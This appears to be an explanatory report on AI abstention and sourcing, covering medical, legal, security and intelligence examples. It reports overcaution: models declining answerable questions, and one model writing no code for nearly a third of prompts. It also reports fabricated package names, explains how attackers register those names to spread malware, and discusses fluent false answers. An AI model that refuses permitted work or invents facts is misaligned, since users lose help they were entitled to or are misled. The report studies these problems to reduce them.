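GPT-4.1's probabilities did change when a key fact was missing. Machcha and colleagues used a conformal method to turn each model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers, meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. In tests without an option to abstain, removing the key fact increased the average size of GPT-4.1's set from 2.4 answers to 3.3. A developer could therefore make the system decline or ask for more information when the set is too large.

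Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option to abstain generally raised uncertainty far more than removing a fact did. Some of that rise is automatic because the added option makes the list longer. When GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step, the average number of options it had not ruled out went from 5.71 to 6.71, exactly as it would if the model could rule out nothing with or without the option to abstain.

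Human annotators also reviewed 49 altered questions that the researchers had given to Qwen models. They judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of them. The models declined 5 of those 38 and 2 of the other 11. Machcha and colleagues infer that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, since 5 of their 7 abstentions (71%) were appropriate. But declining at random would have been appropriate 78% of the time. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that the models could tell which questions needed more information.

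### A woman with worsening vision

Liang and colleagues trained a model, Abstain-R1, to name missing information. One of their example cases describes a 67-year-old woman whose vision is getting worse, but omits how the loss began, whether it affects the centre or the edges of her vision, and what a doctor found on examining her.

Those details would separate several possible causes. Gradual loss in the centre suggests macular degeneration, and gradual loss at the edges suggests glaucoma. Sudden loss with a new headache suggests giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness within days if untreated. Other models in the comparison often assumed the missing details and gave one diagnosis. Abstain-R1 declined to give one, noting what was missing and that several causes remained possible.

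Suppose the chances are 50% for macular degeneration, 35% for glaucoma and 15% for arteritis. A model that guesses macular degeneration is right half the time, so at *L* = 9 its expected score is −4. Declining scores 0, but the woman still doesn't know what to do. If asking about the missing details would raise the chance of a correct answer to 95%, answering afterwards scores 0.5 on average. Asking is therefore the best choice if the harm to her from the delay is less than half a point.

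But a single penalty for all errors ignores how much their harms differ. Mistaking glaucoma for macular degeneration would delay treatment for a disease that usually progresses slowly, while missing arteritis could leave the woman blind. The model should therefore first ask whether her vision loss was sudden and whether she has a new headache, even though arteritis is the least likely cause in this example. If the answer is yes, it can tell her to get emergency care without naming a diagnosis.

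### Counting both kinds of mistake

Liang and colleagues also report how often models needlessly refuse to answer complete medical cases and how often they fail to decline cases with facts missing. The table applies these rates to 100 cases of each type. Bad answers are wrong answers to complete cases plus any answers to incomplete ones.

| Model | Complete: right | Complete: wrong | Complete: declined | Incomplete: answered | Bad answers in total |
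|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 8 | 1 | 86 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 8 | 1 | 79 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39 | 56 | 5 | 100 | 156 |
| Abstain-R1 | 43 | 46 | 11 | 47 | 93 |

Abstain-R1 is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5 3B, and the training eliminated 63 bad answers. The training also made its refusals useful, as it correctly named what was missing in 47 of its 53 refusals of incomplete cases. But DeepSeek-V3 gave fewer bad answers and more than twice as many right ones, because it did much better on the complete cases. With an even mix of complete and incomplete cases, DeepSeek-V3 is the better choice no matter how heavily errors are penalized.

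But if incomplete cases were more common, with 70% lacking a crucial fact, Abstain-R1 would be better than DeepSeek-V3 at any *L* above about 1.3. To choose between them, a hospital would need to know how often its own staff leave out something essential. Newer models have replaced both, and a large model with this kind of training might well do better than either.

### When silence does harm

Tests like these give a model full credit for declining an incomplete case, even if the patient needs help immediately. Abdaljalil and colleagues built their system for scientific claims on the assumption that declining does no harm and that wrongly affirming a claim is the worst error. This is reasonable for a researcher reviewing papers, who can wait for better evidence, but it would be dangerous for someone who tells a hospital's chatbot that her husband has collapsed and isn't breathing. He may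 need chest compressions at once, and his chance of survival falls with every minute of delay.

Under a strict sourcing rule, the chatbot could not tell a user to start chest compressions if its search failed. But if declining does almost as much harm as a wrong answer, the chatbot should answer at lower confidence. For example, when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points (*L* = 9), raising the penalty for declining from 0 to 8 points lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 90% to 10%.

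The hospital can avoid this conflict by storing approved first-aid instructions and having the system show them, with their source, whenever a caller describes certain symptoms. The chatbot then doesn't have to search for a source for the most urgent advice.

Less obvious emergencies are harder to prepare for. The woman with worsening vision may not realise that a new headache matters, so she may not mention it. If the chatbot replied only that it couldn't identify the cause, she might wait weeks for a routine appointment. Under Abstain-R1's reward, a refusal that correctly named the missing details would earn full marks even if it didn't tell her how soon to see a doctor.

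## What does sourcing require in computer security and intelligence work?

To check a legal or medical claim, someone usually has to read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. In computer security, a program can sometimes do the checking. For example, if a model's answer includes software for a programmer to install, another program can look up whether that software exists. Intelligence analysts, by contrast, often have to make judgements that no source states.

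### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made bundles of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code often names the packages the code needs, and it invents some of the names.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 code samples that 16 models wrote in two programming languages. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

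The same invented names often recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name appeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never reappeared for 39%.

An attacker can find a package name that AI models repeatedly make up, register it and upload malicious code under it. A programmer who follows the same suggestion then installs the attacker's code, which can run during installation. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting". Registration is free, and PyPI and npm don't review first-time uploads.

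Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, about the same as for the best models of 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. The experiment cost about $1,160, which an attacker could easily afford. Newer models have come out since, and Churilov didn't test agents that can search a registry before they answer. Such agents might make far fewer of these mistakes.

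The results also show why it matters how often a model declines. The last column below is calculated from Churilov's figures and excludes prompts where the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | No usable answer | Invented a name, share of all prompts | Invented a name, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
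| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 2.15% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 3.39% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate of invented packages per prompt, but only because it wrote no code for nearly a third of the prompts. When it did write code, it was more likely than Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2 to invent a package. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so it might do better at its normal settings.

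### Looking up a package

A registry lookup enforces the sourcing rule for one narrow claim, that a package with a given name exists. A program looks up each name in the registry, and the system removes any name that has no record. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent built this way, which extracts package names from the code, checks them, and tries again with more randomness if one looks invented. After several failures, the agent passes the task to another model.

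Even this simple check can go wrong, because Python code can refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. For example, code that imports `yaml` needs the package PyYAML. Churilov's earlier versions counted many correct import statements as inventions. Fixing this and some smaller problems lowered every model's measured rate of inventions by about a fifth.

A successful lookup also doesn't show that the package is safe. If nobody has registered an invented name, installing it fails with an error. The danger starts when an attacker registers the name, and from then on the lookup succeeds. A lookup at installation therefore adds almost no protection, because the installer already makes the same check. A lookup is more useful when the model writes the code, because the model can remove an invented name before an attacker registers it.

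Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months later and found that 25 had been registered. At least one carried malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of them, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. npm had put up a harmless placeholder for 13 of these, so a basic lookup would have found a record and accepted the name.

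A developer could instead allow only well-known packages. Spracklen and colleagues consider this more effective than a simple lookup, but blunt and in need of constant updating. Such a restriction would also cause over-refusal, since a list of the 20,000 most popular Python packages would have left out more than 96% of PyPI in 2024, including some packages that programmers needed.

### Training away the inventions

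Spracklen and colleagues also tried to stop two small open models from inventing package names. The table shows the share of names that were invented.

| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieving descriptions of real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Asking the model to check its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training on valid answers | 2.7% | 10.3% |
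| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Training worked best, but it cut the share of standard coding problems DeepSeek solved from 51% to 25%, and the share CodeLlama solved from 20% to 16%. A lookup outside the model would catch the unregistered names without this loss.

Retrieval also helped in a later comparison. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that retrieval cut the average package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models. Some methods that change how a model chooses its words raised the rate, one of them to 32.3%.

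*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented package names while the model writes, much as GopherCite blocked false quotations. This is feasible because the list of existing packages is finite, as Spracklen told Communications of the ACM. But the model still needs a way to decline when no package on the list does what the programmer wants, because otherwise it may pick a real package that is wrong for the job.

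### Looking up a vulnerability

Security teams identify known flaws by CVE numbers, which come from an international programme. CVE-2026-92392, for example, is a serious flaw in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. A lookup in the CVE database can catch a number that a model made up. But if a model attached CVE-2026-92392 to a flaw in a web browser, the lookup would miss the error, so the checker also has to compare the product and version with the record.

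Even a matching record doesn't show that a particular system is in danger. This flaw matters only if curl uploads data to a malicious server, and an attacker would need several other conditions to hold before taking control of the machine. A model could therefore cite a genuine record and still be wrong to tell a hospital to shut down every computer with curl on it.

A missing record is also weak evidence that a flaw's number was invented. The curl project assigns numbers to minor flaws before it publishes their records, sometimes several weeks before. A checker that treated every number without a record as invented would repeat the mistake Gemini 2.5 Flash made with missing court opinions. The source of a severity score also needs checking. The curl project never publishes numerical severity scores for its flaws, although other organisations do, so a model that attributed such a score to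 curl would be wrong about the source even if the score was right.

### What false reports cost curl

Anyone can report a suspected flaw to curl, and its small team has to investigate. The project began paying rewards for valid reports in 2019. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that curl was getting about two reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", and only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team received one genuine report about every ten weeks.

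A reward scheme like this encourages guessing for the same reason accuracy benchmarks do. A valid report earns money, and a false one has almost no consequences for the sender. Stenberg tried to discourage false reports, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. He shamed others in public, which helped, but not enough. The rewards stopped at the end of January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced.

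The project briefly took reports on GitHub, then returned in March to its old platform, HackerOne, without the rewards. By then the reports were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that about 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, although nearly every report showed signs of AI. Ending the rewards may have deterred careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving quickly, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

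The reports improved, but the team's work didn't decrease. By May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to Stenberg. If 15% were valid, the team was confirming about one vulnerability a week while also handling about six reports a week that weren't vulnerabilities, three times as many as in mid-2025. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so its developers could rest. Since late October it has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where others can help assess them.

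### A demonstration instead of a citation

A report can cite a genuine line of curl's code but be wrong about what the line does, and the developers then have to read the code to find out. A reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the problem, lets them check the claim by running it. Having to write one also shifts work to the sender, who should discover that an imagined flaw doesn't appear. Once the developers have fixed a real flaw, they can use the reproducer to test that it stays fixed.

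In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported CVE-2026-92392 with a complete reproducer, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how Anthropic's automated scanner sent the team 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once in November, also with reproducers. The team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the fix proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

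Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, compared with roughly 58% of curl's reports earlier in 2026, when about 43% were ordinary bugs and about 15% were vulnerabilities. But only 11% of the scanner's reports were vulnerabilities, partly because curl had raised its threshold for counting minor flaws. The reproducers were good evidence that something happened when the code ran, but they didn't show whether it mattered. Stenberg found that many of the problems were unlikely to affect anyone in practice.

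Demonstrations also work only for some claims. A single run can prove that a program crashes but not that a package is safe. To support a claim of safety, a model would have to cite an audit or list the tests it had done, and the user would still have to judge whether that evidence was enough.

### Judgement in intelligence work

US intelligence agencies had sourcing rules long before they used chatbots. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out these rules in two directives.

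Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered note whenever they cite a source directly or part of their analysis depends on one. The note should point to the most original usable source and must give enough detail for a reader with the right access to find it. A model relying only on its parametric knowledge couldn't meet this requirement.

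Analysts also have to describe anything about a source that bears on their judgement, such as its age, its possible bias or the chance that someone planted it to deceive them. This goes further than the usual tests of groundedness, which a false claim can pass if a planted document fully supports it, just as the Red Bull slogan supported GopherCite's claim about wings.

If a crisis leaves no time for full sourcing, the directive lets analysts send the report first and reissue it with its sources within 30 days. A hospital or security team could adopt a similar rule for urgent warnings, though a correction a month later would be little use to someone who had already acted on a false warning.

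Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the analysis itself. Analysts must separate what their sources report from what they assume or conclude. They must also express both likelihood, which is the chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence, which concerns the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. The directive gives each likelihood term a range, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" or "probably" and 80% to 95% for "very likely". Analysts can't put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them.

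An invented report on a break-in at a company shows how this works:

| Sentence | Type | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder used an administrator's password on 3 March. | Reported information | Cite the login record and describe its reliability |
| We assume that nobody altered the login record. | Assumption | Explain what would change if it were wrong |
| The intruder was probably a criminal group. | Judgement | Give the likelihood and cite the evidence it depends on |
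| We have low confidence in this judgement because the record covers only two days. | Confidence | State it separately and give the reason |

A strict sourcing rule would leave only the first sentence, because no document identifies the intruder. The directive lets the analyst go beyond the sources if the reader can see where that happens. It also tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Every judgement still needs relevant information and clear reasoning behind it.

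Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI. An analyst who gets a fact from a chatbot should still look for the document behind it, because Directive 206 calls for the most original source.

A model that wrote threat reports in this way would need a different test from those that count right, wrong and declined answers. An evaluator could collect the judgements it called "likely" and check whether 55% to 80% of them were true. If only 40% were, the model would be overconfident, and if 95% were, it would be too cautious. This test requires knowing which judgements were true, but investigators may never learn who broke into a company's network. In those cases, an evaluator could review the model's reports against the standards in Directive 203, as the directive requires agencies to do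 regularly with their own reports. Reviewers can mark down a hidden assumption or a poorly described source without knowing whether the conclusion was right.

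## What does declining cost the user?

When a model declines, the user loses any right answer it would have given and may turn to a less careful source. Researchers have measured the lost answers fairly well but know much less about what people do after a refusal.

### Right answers lost to a bad search

When a search finds only irrelevant documents, a model may decline a question that it could have answered with no documents at all. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, measured this in small open models. The researchers asked each model simple factual questions many times without documents, to find out which answers it knew, and then asked them again with ten passages. They made the irrelevant passages hard to dismiss by choosing ones that resembled the question in wording and meaning.

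The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on questions in Chinese, partly calculated from the published rates.

| Passages supplied | Right | Wrong | Declined | Known questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant | 11% | 53% | 36% | 35.5% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

When given only irrelevant passages, the model declined more than a third of the questions it knew and answered another half incorrectly, up from 22% without documents. Declining therefore accounts for a little over half of the correct answers it lost on these questions, and being misled accounts for the rest.

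Zhou, Huang and colleagues count these refusals as mistakes because the model had shown it could answer the questions from memory, but under the sourcing rule they are correct because no passage supported an answer. A model that followed the rule perfectly would decline all the known questions after such a search, even though it got 78% of them right from memory. At that accuracy, withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On the other questions, the model's memory was almost never right, so withholding those answers deprived users of very little.

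Training can make a model decline more or fewer of the questions it knows the answer to. R-Tuning raised the share of known questions that Qwen declined after a bad search from 35.5% to 67.8%. The researchers also trained a version on questions with irrelevant passages, where the target was the right answer if the model knew it and a refusal if it didn't. That version declined 27% of the known questions after a bad search, and its right answers rose from 11% to 33% of all questions.

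But this version also declined 23% of questions when one of the passages contained the answer, and its share of right answers fell from 86% to 64%. It had learned to decline whatever it couldn't answer from memory. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the search fails. If an error cancels out one right answer (*L* = 1), the training helps only when more than about 29% of searches find nothing relevant. If an error cancels out nine (*L* = 9), the training helps when more than about 4% of searches find nothing relevant, because it prevents so many wrong answers after a bad search.

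Large models can also decline too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the questions it attempted but declined 57% of the questions it should have answered.

The closest estimate for a more recent commercial model comes from Kalai and colleagues. Their remedy for guessing reduced Gemini 3 Pro's right answers by about 10 per 100 questions but prevented nearly twice as many errors. They gave the model no documents, so their test doesn't measure how often such a model declines after a bad search.

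### A trial with law students

A lawyer cares more about the finished memo and how long it took than about single questions. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared two AI tools with no AI. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, retrieves legal sources. OpenAI's o1-preview reasons at length before answering but had no legal database.

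The 127 students came from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. Each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint, as Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, describes. They did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups that used the tools on different tasks. Law professors graded the work. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) gives these results, compared with no AI:

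| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, in four of six tasks | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, in five of six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 3 | 11 |

According to the preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students with Vincent produced roughly as many hallucinations as students with no AI. If everyone finished, students completed 254 assignments with each tool, so o1-preview added about three hallucinations per 100 assignments compared with Vincent. The totals are small (3 for Vincent and 11 for o1-preview), and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time even if the tools were equally prone to hallucination.

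Students in the trial saved about as much time with Vincent as with o1-preview, so there is no sign that sourcing slows people down. Vincent improved quality less, and only o1-preview improved the legal analysis itself, in three tasks. This difference may have little to do with sourcing. Vincent was built on GPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), and GPT-4o doesn't reason at length as o1-preview does. A fair test of the effect of sourcing would give both groups the same model and only one group a legal database.

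The grading may also have favoured fluent work. The overall quality score averaged five criteria, three of which (organisation, clarity and professionalism) concern presentation. Accuracy counted for a fifth, so a well-written memo with an invented case could still have scored well. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except for o1-preview on a task that focused on one supplied document. This suggests that a reasoning model benefits from being given the source. Products that combine reasoning with a legal database already exist, so lawyers no longer have to choose between the two.

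The trial measured how using sources affected the time students spent on tasks, but it did not isolate the effect of declining. Students reported only how many minutes each task took. That total would include any time they spent looking elsewhere after Vincent gave no answer, as well as the time they spent checking citations.

That leaves the time needed for checking largely unmeasured. Schwarcz wrote in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026) that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted legal work has in many contexts been slower than doing the work directly, but gave no figures. A rough calculation shows how that could happen. In the tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-5's answers about the GDPR contained about 18 claims each. If opening a source and finding the right passage took two minutes per claim, checking one answer would take about 36 minutes.

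### How people react to a refusal

People are more satisfied with answers they suspect are wrong than with refusals. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with AI responses that were true, false or refusals, and asked them to rate their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. People who saw no refusals gave true answers about 3.8 on average and false ones about 3.0. A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" scored about 1.2. Participants did have doubts about the false answers, which they rated as less accurate than the true ones.

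In one study, people rated a system's answers as equally accurate whether it declined none of the 18 questions, 2 or 4. The refusals did not make the other answers more credible, even though they showed that the system doesn't answer everything.

These ratings measure how satisfied participants were with the answers, not whether the answers would benefit someone who needed them. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose from a false answer, unlike a patient asking about a drug. The ratings still matter for training, because a developer who rewards whatever users rate highly will teach a model to make something up rather than decline.

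What users do after a model declines to answer may matter more than how they feel about it. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), users of a curated AI tool for policy and development research described how they reacted when it replied that it couldn't answer. One found this useful in itself, and others treated it as a reason to rephrase the question. Another warned that if it kept happening, they were "just going to go and use Google."

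If users who get no answer ask another chatbot instead, some of the benefit of declining is lost. In the example of a thousand questions, the sourcing rule prevented 120 errors. If half of the users who got no answer asked a chatbot that was only as accurate as the withheld answers, they would get 60 of those errors anyway. At *L* = 9, the rule's advantage over answering everything would fall from 900 points to 450. Nobody seems to have measured how often lawyers or doctors turn to another chatbot in this way.

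Occasionally declining to advise can also make some people more willing to take an AI's advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. For one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions.

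| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among the less confident group could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions probably isn't. About three quarters of the participants were in the less confident group, so the gains and losses almost exactly cancel out in the average for the whole sample. The researchers think confident people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, and that silence gives them a rest.

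The comparison may make silence look slightly better than it is. In place of the two silent turns, the AI recommended a particular good option to the group that always got advice, even if they had already chosen another good one, which could annoy people who knew their choice was sound. The AI also withheld advice at random, and its advice was never wrong, so the experiment measures how people react to silence, not the value of withholding bad advice.

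A false answer can remove a doubt that would have protected the user, while a refusal at least leaves that doubt in place. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Participants with access to its answers almost never said they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising errors helped, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

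### Citations that few people open

Most users don't check the sources in an answer, though being able to check them is one argument for sourced answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links chosen at random from other people's questions.

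People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, although relevant links raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one. People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over the number to see the address. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so random citations gained trust mainly from people who didn't check them.

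Votes from ordinary users fit this pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers from AI search systems. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, this preference was almost as strong for citations that were irrelevant to their claims (coefficient 0.273) as for citations that supported them (0.285). These are correlations, and users may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons.

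Clicks are rarer still in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. Google's AI summaries appeared on about 18% of searches, and people clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to those pages. The researchers recorded at most three sources per summary, so they may have missed a few clicks. In a small study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students who had to judge whether chatbots' answers were accurate still clicked only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate among nine systems.

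Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, so they may open more sources than people searching at home. But invented citations in court filings show that some lawyers don't check. The sourcing rule will protect most people only if software or the vendor's staff check the sources before the answer reaches the user.

### Ways to lower the cost

Finding the right document is the most effective remedy in these studies. In tests by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, replacing one of ten irrelevant passages with a relevant one eliminated refusals and raised the share of right answers from 11% to 86%. Adding more relevant passages brought no significant gain in precision. A firm whose legal tool often declines should therefore check the search before trying to make the model answer more often.

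A second search before declining applies the same idea with fewer resources. The best evidence for it comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose second search of the medical guidelines found full support for many more claims. But that search covered only documents the model already had, so it was more likely to find support than a new search of the whole web. Simply allowing more searches can make results worse, as it did for the research agents that Onweller and colleagues tested.

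Suppose a second search finds sources for 100 of the 300 questions that the system in the earlier example declined. If the system then gives users 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, its score at *L* = 9 rises from 350 to 400. The benefit would be smaller if hard-to-find sources are also less reliable.

When only some of an answer has support, the system can give that part. This would have kept nearly everything GPT-5 wrote about the GDPR. None of these studies tested how users react to a partial answer. Unless what remains is useful, a partial answer won't avoid the worst of the dissatisfaction that Nahar and colleagues measured. The user also still has to learn what is missing, as the court question about Cooper and Nelson showed.

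Explaining a refusal also helps, but only when refusals are rare. Nahar and colleagues added a short reason to some refusals, saying that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. When the system declined 2 of 18 questions, this raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it declined 4, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Even 1.91 is well below the 3.0 that people gave to false answers. These reasons were generic, but a specific one, such as that the database lacks Nelson's sentencing judgment, gives a lawyer something to look for. A user in *Learning from AVA* suggested something similar, that the tool point people to places that might have the answer.

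A system can also check what the model knows before declining. Zhou, Huang and colleagues measured how consistent a model's answers were with and without the retrieved passages. If the answers were consistent without the passages, the system could ignore them and use the model's memory. It declined only if the model seemed not to know the answer with or without the passages. With this method, the version of the model trained on irrelevant passages declined 18% of the questions it knew, down from 46% with a simple confidence threshold, and wrong answers to known questions fell from 10% to 6%. Every passage in these tests was irrelevant, which is the situation where the method can help most.

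A system that answers from memory can give right answers it would otherwise withhold, but this breaks the sourcing rule, so it would at least have to mark those answers as unsourced. Such marks work only if they are in the right places. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers added warnings to all the wrong responses and none of the correct ones, acceptance of wrong responses fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. When they placed the warnings using the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 warnings fell on correct responses, and the warnings had no significant effect on what people accepted.

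## Should an unsourced claim be withheld, or given with a warning?

A model may have learned in training that a drug is safe in pregnancy but find no document that confirms it. Under the strict sourcing rule, it withholds the claim. It could instead give the claim and mark it as unsourced, so the user can decide what to do with it.

### What a warning has to achieve

Putting the same warning on every answer does little good. In the invented system that receives 1,000 questions, such a warning would indicate only the overall error rate of 15.5%, so readers wouldn't know which answers to check and would soon stop noticing the warning. If only the 300 unsourced answers had a warning, it would mark answers with a 40% chance of error, compared with 5% for the rest.

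People also have to act on the warnings. Suppose that users keep all 180 of the right unsourced answers and still rely on a share *s* of the 120 wrong ones. Warnings are better than withholding if 120*sL* is less than 180, which means *s* must be below 1.5/*L*. At *L* = 9, users would have to reject more than five in six of the wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which people still accepted 34% of wrong responses when every warning was in the right place. At that rate, warnings are better only up to an *L* of about 4.4. This limit is optimistic, because most of the warnings in the invented system would be on right answers, and users would probably discard some of those.

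### Fluent mistakes and a duty to tell the truth

Readers often judge a claim by how it sounds, and a model's false claims sound like its true ones. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output that contains factual errors, misleading references or bias. They worry more about small mistakes and oversimplifications than about absurd inventions. Even experts may accept these subtler errors, which could gradually degrade what a society knows.

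They also think that disclaimers are too easy to miss. Google's help page for Gemini, for example, warned that the chatbot could be wrong and offered a button for checking its answers against Google Search. It also warned that the button could be wrong and that the web pages it found might be inaccurate. It told users to evaluate those pages themselves, but users who could do all this checking reliably might not have needed the chatbot.

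Wachter and colleagues looked for existing duties to tell the truth in European Union law and found few. Most apply only to particular sectors, professions or state institutions, and many are vague. The precedent they find most promising is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. This precedent is limited because Google was liable only once it had learned of the problem, whereas a patient needs the first answer to be right. The European Commission has since withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, one of the proposed laws they had hoped to build on.

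They therefore propose a new legal duty for companies that provide general-purpose models or commercial products built on them. Providers would have to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on a wide and representative range of sources, and involve the public in deciding how to do this. The duty would often be a reason to withhold a claim, but it isn't a rule that models must withhold every claim they can't source. The University of Oxford (2024) reported that the proposals include building fact-checking and confidence scores into a model's output, so a provider could perhaps meet the duty by clearly marking a doubtful claim.

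One objection is that such a duty could make models far too cautious. A company that had to pay for false statements but never for silence would do best to withhold almost everything, including advice that could save a life. Any such law would need to cover harmful silence too. Another objection is that providers can't know when a model is likely to be wrong. Wachter and colleagues themselves wrote that language models have no internal conception of confidence, but Nguyen and colleagues later found signals inside open models that usually distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. It seems reasonable to expect providers to make some use of these signals.

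### What may a speaker assert?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. One of his main arguments concerns a lottery. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets and the draw has taken place, but neither of us has heard the result. If I tell you flatly that your ticket lost, I am very probably right, but you could fairly complain that I didn't know it.

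A source might matter even when a model is usually right. Suppose your lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If a newspaper prints the winning number, I can tell you that you lost, although the chance of a misprint may be greater than one in a million. The newspaper connects my statement to the actual draw, while the odds would have been the same whichever ticket won. A model that is 95% confident from general patterns is in some ways like a person who knows only the odds. The break-even formula leaves out this difference because it depends only on how likely the answer is to be right.

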